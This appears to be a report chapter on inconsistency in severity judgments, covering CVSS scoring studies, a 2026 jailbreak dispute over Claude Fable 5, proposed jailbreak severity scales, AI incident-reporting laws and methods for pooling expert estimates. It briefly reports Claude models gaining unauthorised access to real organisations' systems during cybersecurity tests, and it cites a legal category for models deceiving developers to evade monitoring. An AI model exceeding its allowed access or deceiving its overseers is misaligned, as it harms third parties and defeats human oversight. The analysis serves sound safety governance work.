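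If a published rule is wrong, every reviewer will apply the same mistake, turning noise into bias. The company should therefore keep the original scores and the reasons for them, so that it can revisit the rule when evidence arrives. It also has to decide who writes the rule. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, carers and community health workers may judge a chatbot differently from psychiatrists, and consulting them would probably increase disagreement before it produced a better rule.

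A panel that judges dangerous capabilities needs to separate disputes about facts from disputes about standards. If two experts disagree over whether an attack works on a fully protected browser, more testing may settle it, and averaging their estimates is reasonable in the meantime. If they disagree over whether a browser and an operating system amount to "many" critical systems, testing won't help, but OpenAI could settle the question in its framework before the next panel meets.

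## Severity scales for red-team findings and incidents

An organisation that wants all its reviewers to apply the same rule usually writes a severity scale. The grade can have immediate consequences. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic cut its disclosure window for software flaws from 90 days to 30 for those of high or critical severity, and to 45 for all others. A reviewer who grades a flaw medium instead of high gives the software's maintainers 15 more days to fix it, but leaves its users uninformed for up to 15 days longer. Security analysts have graded software flaws on a common scale for nearly two decades, and their record is a useful guide to how consistently reviewers will apply the new scales for AI.

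### How a scale reduces noise

Reviewers who agree about a finding can still score it differently on a scale from 1 to 10 if the points aren't defined. Anchors, short descriptions of each point, reduce this problem. On a scale for ease of attack, the lowest point might be "needs expert prompting and many retries" and the highest "works on the first try". Anchors fail when a case fits none of them. The psychiatrists who rated chatbots had this problem with an answer that recommended a doctor but didn't say it came from an AI.

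Severity also combines several questions, such as how much damage an attack could do and how many people could carry it out. Scoring each question on its own axis makes every reviewer consider the same questions, and combining the scores with a formula gives them the same weights each time. In the earlier example, Chloe ranked two incidents in the opposite order from her colleagues, perhaps because she cared more about deception than about damage. Fixed weights would stop that preference from affecting her overall scores, though she might still see more deception in an incident than Ana did.

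A reference case is an already scored example that fixes what a point on a severity scale means. It can settle details that a definition leaves open. Reviewers may interpret "serious harm to some users" differently, but they can all compare a new data leak with last year's, which scored 3, and decide whether the new one is worse.

Comparing cases is often easier than scoring them. Ana and Ben gave scores 20 points apart but ranked the incidents identically, so asking them only which was worse would have removed the level noise (differences in harshness). Chloe would still have disagreed. A ranking also can't show whether the worst finding in a mild batch is bad enough to require action. Reviewers can address this by placing each new finding between two reference cases, for example above one that scored 5 and below one that scored 8. The organisation then has to choose and score its reference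 cases carefully, because a mistake in one will affect every finding that reviewers compare with it.

### Disagreement between CVSS users

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which grades software flaws from 0 to 10, has axes, anchors, a formula and worked examples, yet its users still disagree a great deal. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and how badly it exposes confidential data. Each question has two to four permitted answers. The formula converts the answers into a score, which is rated Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) or Critical (9.0 and above). FIRST, which maintains CVSS, publishes a specification, a user guide and 29 scored examples, and intends the score not to depend on who assigns it.

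Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested this with 196 people who had used CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. In the winter of 2020–21, each person scored four security issues from a set of eight. The analysis focused on three questions that experienced analysts had said often caused arguments.

| Issue | Question | Most common answer | Share choosing it |
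|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in Google Chrome | Where can the attack come from? | Network | about 70% |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | Where can the attack come from? | Local | about 60% |
| Flaw in a banking app | Where can the attack come from? | Network | about 60% |
| Malicious code in a web link | Must a user do something? | Yes | 76% |
| Malicious code stored on a website | Must a user do something? | Yes | 58% |
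| Five of the flaws | Does the damage cross a security boundary? | No | about 60% for each |

CVSS calls the last question Scope. With a 60–40 split, two analysts chosen at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. One respondent made the same comparison: "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses". For the two flaws involving malicious web code, only a minority gave the answer that Wunder and colleagues derived from the official examples, so a majority vote would have made the answers more consistent but wrong.

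The effect of one disputed answer depends on the others. Analysts who agreed on the remaining six questions about the Chrome flaw could reach any of these scores, calculated with the official formula:

| | Damage stays within the boundary | Damage crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| **Network attack** | 8.8 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |
| **Local attack** | 7.8 (High) | 8.6 (High) |

The official score is 8.8. Choosing "local" lowers it by one point but does not change the band. A different answer on Scope raises it by 0.8 and makes the flaw Critical, so a company that acts on bands would notice only the Scope disagreement.

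Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how often respondents answered correctly. Consulting the official documents while scoring helped, but only about a quarter of respondents did so, and roughly 30% had never read them. In a test question on what "availability" covers, 112 of the 196 respondents included the availability of data, which the user guide excludes. Definitions and reference cases can't reduce noise if reviewers don't look at them. The guidance was also hard to use because FIRST had spread the advice on difficult cases over three documents.

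Some analysts defeated the purpose of the axes by choosing a grade first and then picking answers that produced it. One respondent thought an issue deserved a Low score and got there "by arbitrarily selecting Physical attack vector", an answer that means the attacker has to touch the device. The answers then look like evidence for the grade when they were chosen to fit it.

Because Wunder and colleagues selected contentious questions, their figures probably overstate the disagreement on an average CVSS question. Respondents also worked from short descriptions, whereas analysts usually know the software better and often have colleagues check their scores. The study did not analyse agreement on the questions about damage to data and services, because the answers depend so much on context, but these questions may be just as noisy in practice. FIRST has since released CVSS 4.0 (2023), which replaced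 Scope with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for the other systems an attack affects.

### The same analysts nine months later

The survey showed how much analysts differ from one another. Wunder and colleagues also tested how consistent each analyst was over time. Nine months later, they invited respondents back, and 59 each rescored two issues from the first survey, mixed with two new ones. Any difference between an analyst's two scores for the same issue is occasion noise, unless the analyst had learned something relevant in the meantime.

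| Issue | Analysts | Same band | Lower band | Higher band | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a website | 32 | 19 | 5 | 8 | 41% |
| Server reveals its software version | 32 | 21 | 5 | 6 | 34% |
| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 | 44% |
| Missing protection for a login cookie | 27 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 56% |
| **Total** | **118 ratings** | **67** | **24** | **27** | **43%** |

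The study's best-known result is that 68% of these analysts gave different severity ratings the second time. This appears to count anyone who changed at least one of their two grades. Only 43% of the grades changed. The two figures are consistent, because if each grade has a 43% chance of changing, independently of the other, about 68% of people will change at least one (1 − 0.57²).

The changes were upward about as often as downward, which suggests fluctuation rather than a general shift towards harsher or milder grading. But the issues were not typical. Wunder and colleagues picked the web and Acrobat flaws because analysts disagreed about them more than about similar flaws. The other two issues are security weaknesses that cause no damage on their own, and some respondents thought CVSS should not apply to them at all. Measuring by band can also miss large changes while counting small ones,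 since a move from 6.9 to 7.0 counts as a change and one from 7.0 to 8.9 does not.

This result can't simply be subtracted from the disagreement between analysts, because one part of the study measured answers to individual questions and the other measured final bands. Still, if analysts often grade the same case differently the second time, some of the disagreement between colleagues probably comes from the same inconsistency. An AI company whose reviewers disagree about a jailbreak should therefore have them score it again before concluding that they hold different principles.

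### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a disagreement over the severity of one jailbreak took a leading AI model offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to its Project Glasswing partners, a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

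Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and gave no details about the threat. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

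According to Anthropic, the jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. People who had seen or heard about this result judged it very differently.

| Who judged it | Verdict | Evidence available | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Serious enough to report to the government | Its own research | Major investor in Anthropic; cloud provider |
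| US government | A national security threat | Amazon's report and calls from other companies | National security; existing conflict with Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Minor, giving access to routine defensive work | Little detail at first; later the report and its own tests | Its newest models were offline |
| Outside security experts | No unique hacking ability | At least one had read the report | Many rely on AI for defensive work |

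The expert who had read the report was Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Anthropic had given her a copy. She concluded that the researchers had obtained the kind of help defenders need from AI every day, and she would not call it a bypass. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that on Monday 15 June she and dozens of other specialists signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". They argued that other commercial and open models could reproduce the results.

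Little of this disagreement is clearly noise, partly because the judges did not have the same evidence. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic described the claim as resting on "verbal evidence". The administration described its source as a highly credible partner. Some of the disagreement could have disappeared if everyone had read the report before Friday afternoon.

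Interests may explain more of the disagreement. Anthropic had an obvious reason to consider the jailbreak minor. Amazon's interests are harder to infer, because it reported a company in which it had a large investment. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the government was acting on objective security concerns or on its hostility to Anthropic. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the ban by taking the report seriously.

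The parties also applied different standards. An administration official told Axios that other models were not security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. By that standard, any hole in the safeguards around a Mythos-level model is alarming, even if nothing dangerous has come through it yet. Anthropic and the outside experts looked at what an attacker had gained from this particular hole. Both concerns are reasonable, and more evidence about the report would not have reconciled them.

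Anthropic later tested the report's results on weaker models. Several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and all eight models it tried on the demonstration could reproduce it. That strongly supports Anthropic's view of what the jailbreak had yielded so far, but not necessarily its view of what a more determined attacker might get from the same technique. The end of the controls did not settle the argument either, because by then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Measuring the noise would have required giving the same report to several reviewers with similar expertise and no stake in the outcome.

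### Anthropic's jailbreak scale

Anthropic said the dispute had shown the need for a common way to grade jailbreaks, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. After the relaunch, it published an early version of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The five levels are None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Scorers assess a jailbreak on four axes.

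| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many attack tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI an attack needs | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
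| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

A scorer first rates capability gain from 0 to 4. If the rating is 0, the jailbreak is classified as CJS-0 and scoring stops. Otherwise, the scorer adds up all four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level if they think the rubric underestimates the risk, but they can't lower it.

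Stopping immediately at a score of 0 on the first axis makes sense. On a scale where each step multiplies the seriousness, adding scores is like multiplying the underlying quantities, and anything multiplied by zero is zero. A famous, easy and widely applicable technique does no extra harm if attackers gain nothing from it. But the rule also makes the line between 0 and 1 on the first axis far more important than any other.

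Take two imaginary scorers, Dev and Elin. For simplicity, suppose that every axis runs from 0 to 4 and that sums of 1–4 are Low, 5–8 Medium, 9–12 High and 13–16 Critical. (These ranges are for illustration and are not Anthropic's.)

| Jailbreak | Scorer | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease | Discoverability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Dev | 0 | – | – | – | stop | **None** |
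| X | Elin | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 10 | **High** |
| Y | Dev | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 | **High** |
| Y | Elin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | **High** |
| Z | Dev | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | **Medium** |
| Z | Elin | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | **High** |

The scorers differ by one point on capability gain for both X and Y. The difference doesn't affect the result for Y, but it moves the result for X by three levels, because Dev stops at the first axis while Elin goes on to add nine points from the others. On jailbreak Z, Elin scores one point harsher on every axis. Her total is therefore four points higher, which is exactly the width of a band in this example, so a scorer who was consistently that much harsher would always end up one level above Dev once both had passed the first axis.

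Summing the scores therefore partly cancels disagreements that are unrelated across axes, but not consistent harshness. If Dev and Elin's differences on the four axes are unrelated, with a standard deviation of one point each, the difference between their sums has a standard deviation of two points (√4). If Elin is harsher by one point on every axis, their sums differ by four points. Training scorers on the same reference cases would help most with this consistent harshness.

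The first axis needs the most attention, as Anthropic's own examples show. In both, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The first example is set at that time and assumes no other tool could have found the flaw, so the capability gain is large. The second is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output scores zero. These are good reference cases because only the available tools change, not what the model does. Two careful scorers could therefore disagree just because one knows of a rival model that can do the job. Scorers could avoid this by agreeing on a dated list of tools and testing them, as Anthropic did with its eight models.

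Under those tests, the jailbreak in the June dispute would score at or near zero on capability gain, and a zero would end the scoring. Officials who thought the jailbreak gave attackers even a slight advantage would have gone on to score its breadth, ease and discoverability. The scale would have helped the parties see where they disagreed, but it would not have settled whether to compare Fable with existing tools or to worry about Mythos.

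### Raising a grade but never lowering it

Anthropic lists several reasons for raising a level. A narrow technique might reveal a critical flaw in widely used software, a weakness might take a long time to fix, or a jailbreak might become much worse when combined with others. The one-way rule can reduce noise and makes it harder for a company to downplay an embarrassing finding after scoring it, but it biases grades upward.

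Suppose a jailbreak's true level is 2 (Medium), and scorers are equally likely to give it 1, 2 or 3. They are right on average, so there is no bias, and the noise variance is 0.67. Senior reviewers then look at the provisional level, and the result depends on how good their judgment is.

| Procedure | Average level | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
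| Perfect reviewers who can raise or lower | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Perfect reviewers who can only raise | 2.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Reviewers who raise half the grades at random | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.17 |

Perfect reviewers who can only raise grades correct every 1 to a 2 but have to leave every 3 alone, even when it is too high. This removes most of the noise, adds some bias, and halves the total error. Reviewers who raise grades for reasons unrelated to the true severity increase both bias and noise. Real reviewers will fall somewhere between these two cases, and only comparing their changes with later evidence would show where.

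A company might accept the bias because underrating a dangerous jailbreak does more harm than overrating a harmless one. But overrating also does harm. The filter that Anthropic trained in June blocked more harmless coding requests, and a team that treats too many findings as High will have less time for the worst ones. The rule also protects less against self-interest than it seems to, because a developer that wants a low grade can still score capability gain too low at the start, before any floor applies. Recording the provisional and final levels would let others check for both problems.

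### Other proposed scales

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, CNAS proposed that the US government assess jailbreaks on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is close to Anthropic's breadth, but also covers techniques that work across unrelated fields, such as hacking and biological weapons. Unlocks, which is similar to capability gain, concerns how dangerous the resulting content is and whether people could already get it elsewhere. Diffusion concerns how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique, so it overlaps with discoverability and ease of weaponisation.

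CNAS's depth axis, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft, distinguishes techniques that work for a single reply from those that keep working through a long conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. This seems a useful addition, because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours can do things that no single answer could. A panel using Anthropic's axes might therefore grade the same jailbreak differently from a panel using CNAS's, and training the scorers wouldn't fix that.

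CNAS wants the response to match the assessed risk, but it gives no numbers and no rule for weighting or combining its four axes, so two officials could agree on every axis and still disagree on the overall severity. Its proposed process is stronger, because a standing government body would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreak and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry before judging the risk. In June, this would have given the parties more shared evidence.

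In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The system is a candidate for the common scale that OpenAI said in September was still missing.

Security practitioners have warned against copying CVSS too closely. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that a severity score ignores where someone uses the software. The same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter also argues that an independent body should maintain any jailbreak scale, because developers would otherwise be grading their own products. It favours OWASP, a security organisation developing a broader scoring system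 for AI vulnerabilities, though the newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.

Anthropic published its draft without any test of whether separate scorers assign the same level to the same case. Such a test may soon be possible, because Anthropic now accepts reports of possible Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, researchers can submit findings without signing a confidentiality agreement and may publish them once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Outsiders could then score the published cases independently and compare their results with the company's. The programme does not cover jailbreaks involving biological or chemical weapons, for which open publication would be much riskier.

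### When severity becomes a duty to report

Laws on AI incidents usually turn severity into a yes-or-no question: does the company have to report this or not? Under the European Union's AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
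- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines by type of harm, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to property. A company that signs the code must therefore decide what type of harm an incident caused, as well as whether it is serious.

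California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines partly by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Companies must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

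Reviewers will usually agree on whether somebody died, but they can more easily disagree about whether an AI system "indirectly" led to the death, whether a disruption was irreversible, or whether a model's deception materially increased a risk that has never materialised. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes cases that would test these definitions. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

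Two competent lawyers could read the same log of such a case and give opposite answers about how to classify it. Under SB 53, if nobody had been hurt, they would have to decide whether the model had deceived its developer or had merely gone further than anyone intended, and whether a test of hacking skills counts as a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Under the European definition, they might ask whether unauthorised access alone is serious harm to property, or whether it breached data protection duties.

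A yes-or-no reporting duty also hides the disagreement from the regulator. If one company reports an incident and another doesn't report a nearly identical one, the regulator receives a single report and has nothing to compare it with. Insurance managers were in a similar position when they saw only one underwriter's premium for each customer.

Little seems to have been published on how often people who classify AI incidents agree. The CVSS results are only a rough substitute, since they concern technical questions about software flaws, not causation or legal thresholds. Regulators could gather better evidence by giving compliance teams at several companies the same anonymised incident files and asking each team separately which incidents it would report. The files the teams disagreed on would make good reference cases once the regulator had published its own answers and reasons.

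## Combining independent estimates

Even with a good severity scale, reviewers will disagree to some extent. An organisation can reduce the effect of this disagreement by collecting several independent estimates and combining them by a fixed rule such as the mean or the median, which statisticians call aggregation. To keep the estimates independent, reviewers record them before they learn what other panel members think. Aggregation works well when reviewers make different mistakes, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

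### What averaging does to noise

Suppose *n* judges estimate the severity of one incident. Each judge's error has variance *s*², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of *r*. An *r* of 0 means that one judge's error doesn't help predict another's, and an *r* of 1 means that all the judges make the same error.

To get the variance of the average, start with the sum of the errors. Each judge adds *s*² to its variance, and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of judges adds their covariance, *rs*². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which gives:

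**variance of the mean = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)**

The part with *n* in it shrinks as the panel grows. The rest, *rs*², stays the same however many people join. With *s* at 20 points, the standard deviation of the panel's average is:

| Judges | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 13.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 12.6 |

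With a correlation of 0.4, the first five judges provide most of the noise reduction that any number could. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, point out that sources with correlated errors are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be "remarkably low". In this example, the equivalent number for *n* judges with correlation *r* is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Five judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and an unlimited number to 2.5. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts when it set the warning score for its protein test. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, they were equivalent to 2.3 independent experts.

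Nobody has published the correlation between members' errors for a real AI safety panel, but it is probably positive because members read the same test report, often trained in the same field, and may work for the same company. Talking to one another before they answer increases the correlation.

A noise audit will not find these shared errors. When *r* is 0.4, 40% of the error variance is common to all the judges, which pushes their estimates on any given case in the same direction. The audit measures only the judges' scatter around that shared error, and here the scatter has a standard deviation of 15.5 points. Two panels of five from the same pool would agree quite well, because their averages would typically fall only 6.9 points from the pool's average. But the pool's average would itself typically be off by about 12.6 points, and both panels would share that error.

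Averaging doesn't reduce bias either. If the judges are 10 points too high on average, so is their mean. Lecture slides by the social scientist Scott Page give the expected squared error of a crowd's average as the bias squared, plus the average variance divided by *n*, plus (*n* − 1)/*n* times the average covariance. The last two terms are another form of the formula above. With a bias of 10 and independent errors, the expected squared error is 500 for one judge, 180 for five and 104 for a hundred, and bias accounts for 100 of each total.

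### Close cases stay close

Averaging judgments makes the estimate less noisy but sometimes makes the verdict only slightly more consistent. Suppose a company must act when the severity rating reaches 60, the average judgment in the pool of experts is 55, and their independent errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. A single judge's rating will be 60 or higher about 40% of the time, and the mean of five judges' ratings will be that high about 29% of the time. Two single judges will therefore reach opposite verdicts in about 48% of cases, compared with 41% for two panels of five (2 × 0.29 × 0.71).

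| Judges on each panel | Two panels disagree, pool average 55 | Two panels disagree, pool average 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35% |
| 5 | 41% | 9% |
| 20 | 23% | under 0.1% |

Five judges help a lot when the pool's average is 15 points from the threshold, but only a little when it is five points away. Reducing disagreement to 10% in the five-point case would take about 42 judges. If the pool's average is exactly at the threshold, no number of judges is enough, because every panel is equally likely to land on either side. In a close case, a company would often do better to run another test than to add judges.

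These figures don't measure accuracy. If the incident's true severity were 65, the company should act, but averaging more estimates would make panels reach the wrong verdict more consistently. A single judge would decide that the company should act 40% of the time, a panel of five 29% of the time, and a panel of twenty 13% of the time.

### Diversity and ability

Page's diversity prediction theorem often appears in arguments for mixed panels. It says:

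**crowd's squared error = average squared error − diversity**

Diversity here means the variance of the estimates, so this is the error equation rearranged to put the bias term on the left. For the five severity estimates in the earlier example, which ranged from 50 to 90, it gives 300 − 200 = 100.

For any set of estimates, the theorem guarantees that the mean's squared error is no larger than the members' average squared error. But more diversity doesn't necessarily make the crowd more accurate. If those five estimates were 40, 60, 70, 80 and 100 instead, diversity would double to 400, but the average squared error would rise to 500 and the crowd would be just as wrong as before. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticises the theorem's use in political theory on these grounds, noting that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles. A crowd whose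 members are all perfectly accurate must itself be accurate, but a diverse crowd may just have scattered estimates. A LessWrong post, *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, objects to using the same algebra to argue that people should give up their own opinion for the majority's.

Diversity helps when new judges' errors offset the existing ones. Suppose a panel has one judge, whose errors have a standard deviation of 20, and can add a second. Candidate A's errors also have a standard deviation of 20, but their correlation with the first judge's is 0.8. Candidate B's errors have a standard deviation of 25 and are uncorrelated with the first judge's. B is the better choice despite being noisier alone, because the average of the two judges' estimates has a standard deviation of 16.0 with B and 19.0 with A.

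Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) worked out this trade-off in general in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* They found that the best person to add is the one whose judgments differ most from the other members' judgments, ideally with errors in the opposite direction. A weighted average almost always beats trying to pick the best member, even if everyone is biased, unless the organisation can identify that member with certainty. When they reanalysed an experiment in which people had received misleading information about sports bets, the crowd's predictions were not particularly accurate but still beat those of individuals in every version.

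### Pooling probabilities

Release panels often have to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Suppose five experts estimate 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 80%. The mean is 33% and the median is 25%. A third method is to convert each probability to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), take the geometric mean and convert the result back to a probability. The five odds are 0.11, 0.25, 0.33, 0.43 and 4. Their product is 0.0159, and its fifth root is 0.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 30%.

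If the company's policy required stronger safeguards at 28%, the mean and the odds rule would trigger them, but the median would not. An organisation should therefore fix its rule before seeing the estimates, because a chair who chooses the rule afterwards can determine the outcome.

The rules treat small probabilities very differently. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, another online post, considers two experts who give an event a 1% and a 10% chance. The mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If one of the experts has the right model of the situation and nobody knows which, the mean is correct, since it is the overall probability across the two possibilities. The odds rule makes more sense if both are reading the same kind of evidence with some random error. If one expert says 50% and the other says one in a million, the mean is about 25% and the odds rule gives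 0.1%. Under the odds rule, a single answer of 0% makes the pooled answer 0%, unless another expert answers 100%, in which case the rule gives no answer. One expert's answer seems a poor reason to dismiss a catastrophic risk, so a panel that uses the odds rule should at least forbid answers of 0% and 100%.

Three adjustments are common. Trimming drops the highest and lowest estimates before averaging, which protects the panel from typing errors, wild guesses and members who exaggerate to get their way. Taking the median is an extreme form of trimming. Weighting by past accuracy gives more influence to members with better records, and helps when those records are long enough to separate skill from luck.

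Extremising moves a pooled probability away from 50%, towards the nearer end of the scale. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives one reason to do this, which is that random error tends to pull the average, but not the median, towards 50% because the scale stops at 0% and 100%. An expert who should say 98% can err upwards by only two points but downwards by many.

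The other reason is that experts may hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each sees a different clue and moves to 70%. Every simple pooling rule gives 70%, but someone who had seen all five clues would multiply the odds by 7/3 five times and arrive at 99%. If all five had seen the same clue, 70% would be right and extremising would make the panel overconfident. Members of a release panel usually read the same file, so their situation is closer to that of people who saw the same clue.

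*Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* notes that extremising should push an estimate away from the prior probability, meaning what people would have believed before they saw the evidence, which need not be 50%. The five experts' pooled odds were 0.44. Extremising strongly from 50%, by squaring these odds, gives a probability of 16%. If everyone had instead begun with a prior of 10%, or odds of 0.11, the pooled odds would be 3.9 times the prior odds. Squaring that factor and multiplying the result by the prior odds gives a probability of 63%.

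### The lone dissenter

In the example, four experts think the danger is unlikely and one puts its probability at 80%. The table shows how the 80% estimate affects the combined result under each rule, and how a 99% estimate would affect it.

| Rule | Dissenter says 80% | Dissenter says 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 33% | 37% |
| Median | 25% | 25% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 25% | 25% |
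| Geometric mean of odds | 30% | 45% |
| Mean, with double weight for the dissenter | 41% | 47% |
| Geometric mean of odds, squared | 16% | 41% |

The median and the trimmed mean give the same answer however certain the dissenter is, so if the dissenter is right, they discard the panel's most valuable estimate. The plain mean gives that estimate one-fifth of the weight. The odds rule responds much more to near-certainty, which is useful if the dissenter has found something but dangerous if the dissenter is merely overconfident. Extremising away from 50% further strengthens the majority's view and cuts the pooled answer from 30% to 16%.

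Weighting estimates by past results helps a dissenter only if that person's results already justify more weight. An expert who notices a flaw that everyone else missed may well have no record, because they are new to the panel or come from another field.

Nobody can tell from five numbers alone whether the dissenter has seen a loophole in the safeguards or misread a table. Somebody has to ask, for example through repeated rounds of estimates with feedback on the reasons. Until then, it is safer to report all the estimates along with the pooled figure. A panel with one dissenter can have the same 33% mean as a panel whose five experts all said 33%, and leadership would probably want to treat the two differently.

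### Yes-or-no votes

Some panels vote instead of giving estimates. In 1785, Condorcet proved a theorem about votes between two answers, one of which is correct, when each voter is independently right with the same probability *p*. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, larger groups do worse.

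If nine independent voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time. Even with voters who are right 60% of the time, two separate panels of nine would reach opposite verdicts in 39% of cases, compared with 48% for two single voters.

Both assumptions are doubtful for experts who read the same file. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the votes can still be correlated because they have common causes, such as shared evidence and methods. If a test misses a model's most dangerous ability, everyone who trusts the test will make the same mistake.

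A version of the theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann allows for this. Suppose that in three quarters of cases the evidence is sound and each expert is right 70% of the time, while in the remaining quarter it is misleading and each is right 30% of the time. Overall, each expert is right 60% of the time. The majority of a nine-person panel is then right 70% of the time, compared with 73% if the experts' errors were independent. But no panel, however large, can do better than 75%, because the majority of a large panel is almost always wrong when the evidence is misleading. Once the panel reaches a certain size, the company should spend its money on better evidence rather than more experts.

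Adding voters who are better than chance can still make a majority vote less accurate if they are weaker than the existing voters. Three independent voters who are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority 90% of the time. Adding two who are each right 55% of the time lowers this to 85%. With numerical estimates, the panel could give the weaker members less weight, but a simple majority counts every vote equally.

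Votes also discard information. If each of the five experts votes "dangerous" only when their probability exceeds 50%, the result is four to one against, and nobody learns that the one was at 80% or that another was at 30%. A simple majority also gives equal weight to approving a dangerous model and rejecting a safe one. If nine voters are each right 60% of the time, a simple majority would approve a dangerous model 27% of the time. Requiring seven votes for approval would cut this to 2.5%, but the panel would then reject 77% of safe models. Condorcet's theorem doesn't determine which rule is better, since that depends on how bad each mistake would be.

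### Bias, information and noise in forecasting tournaments

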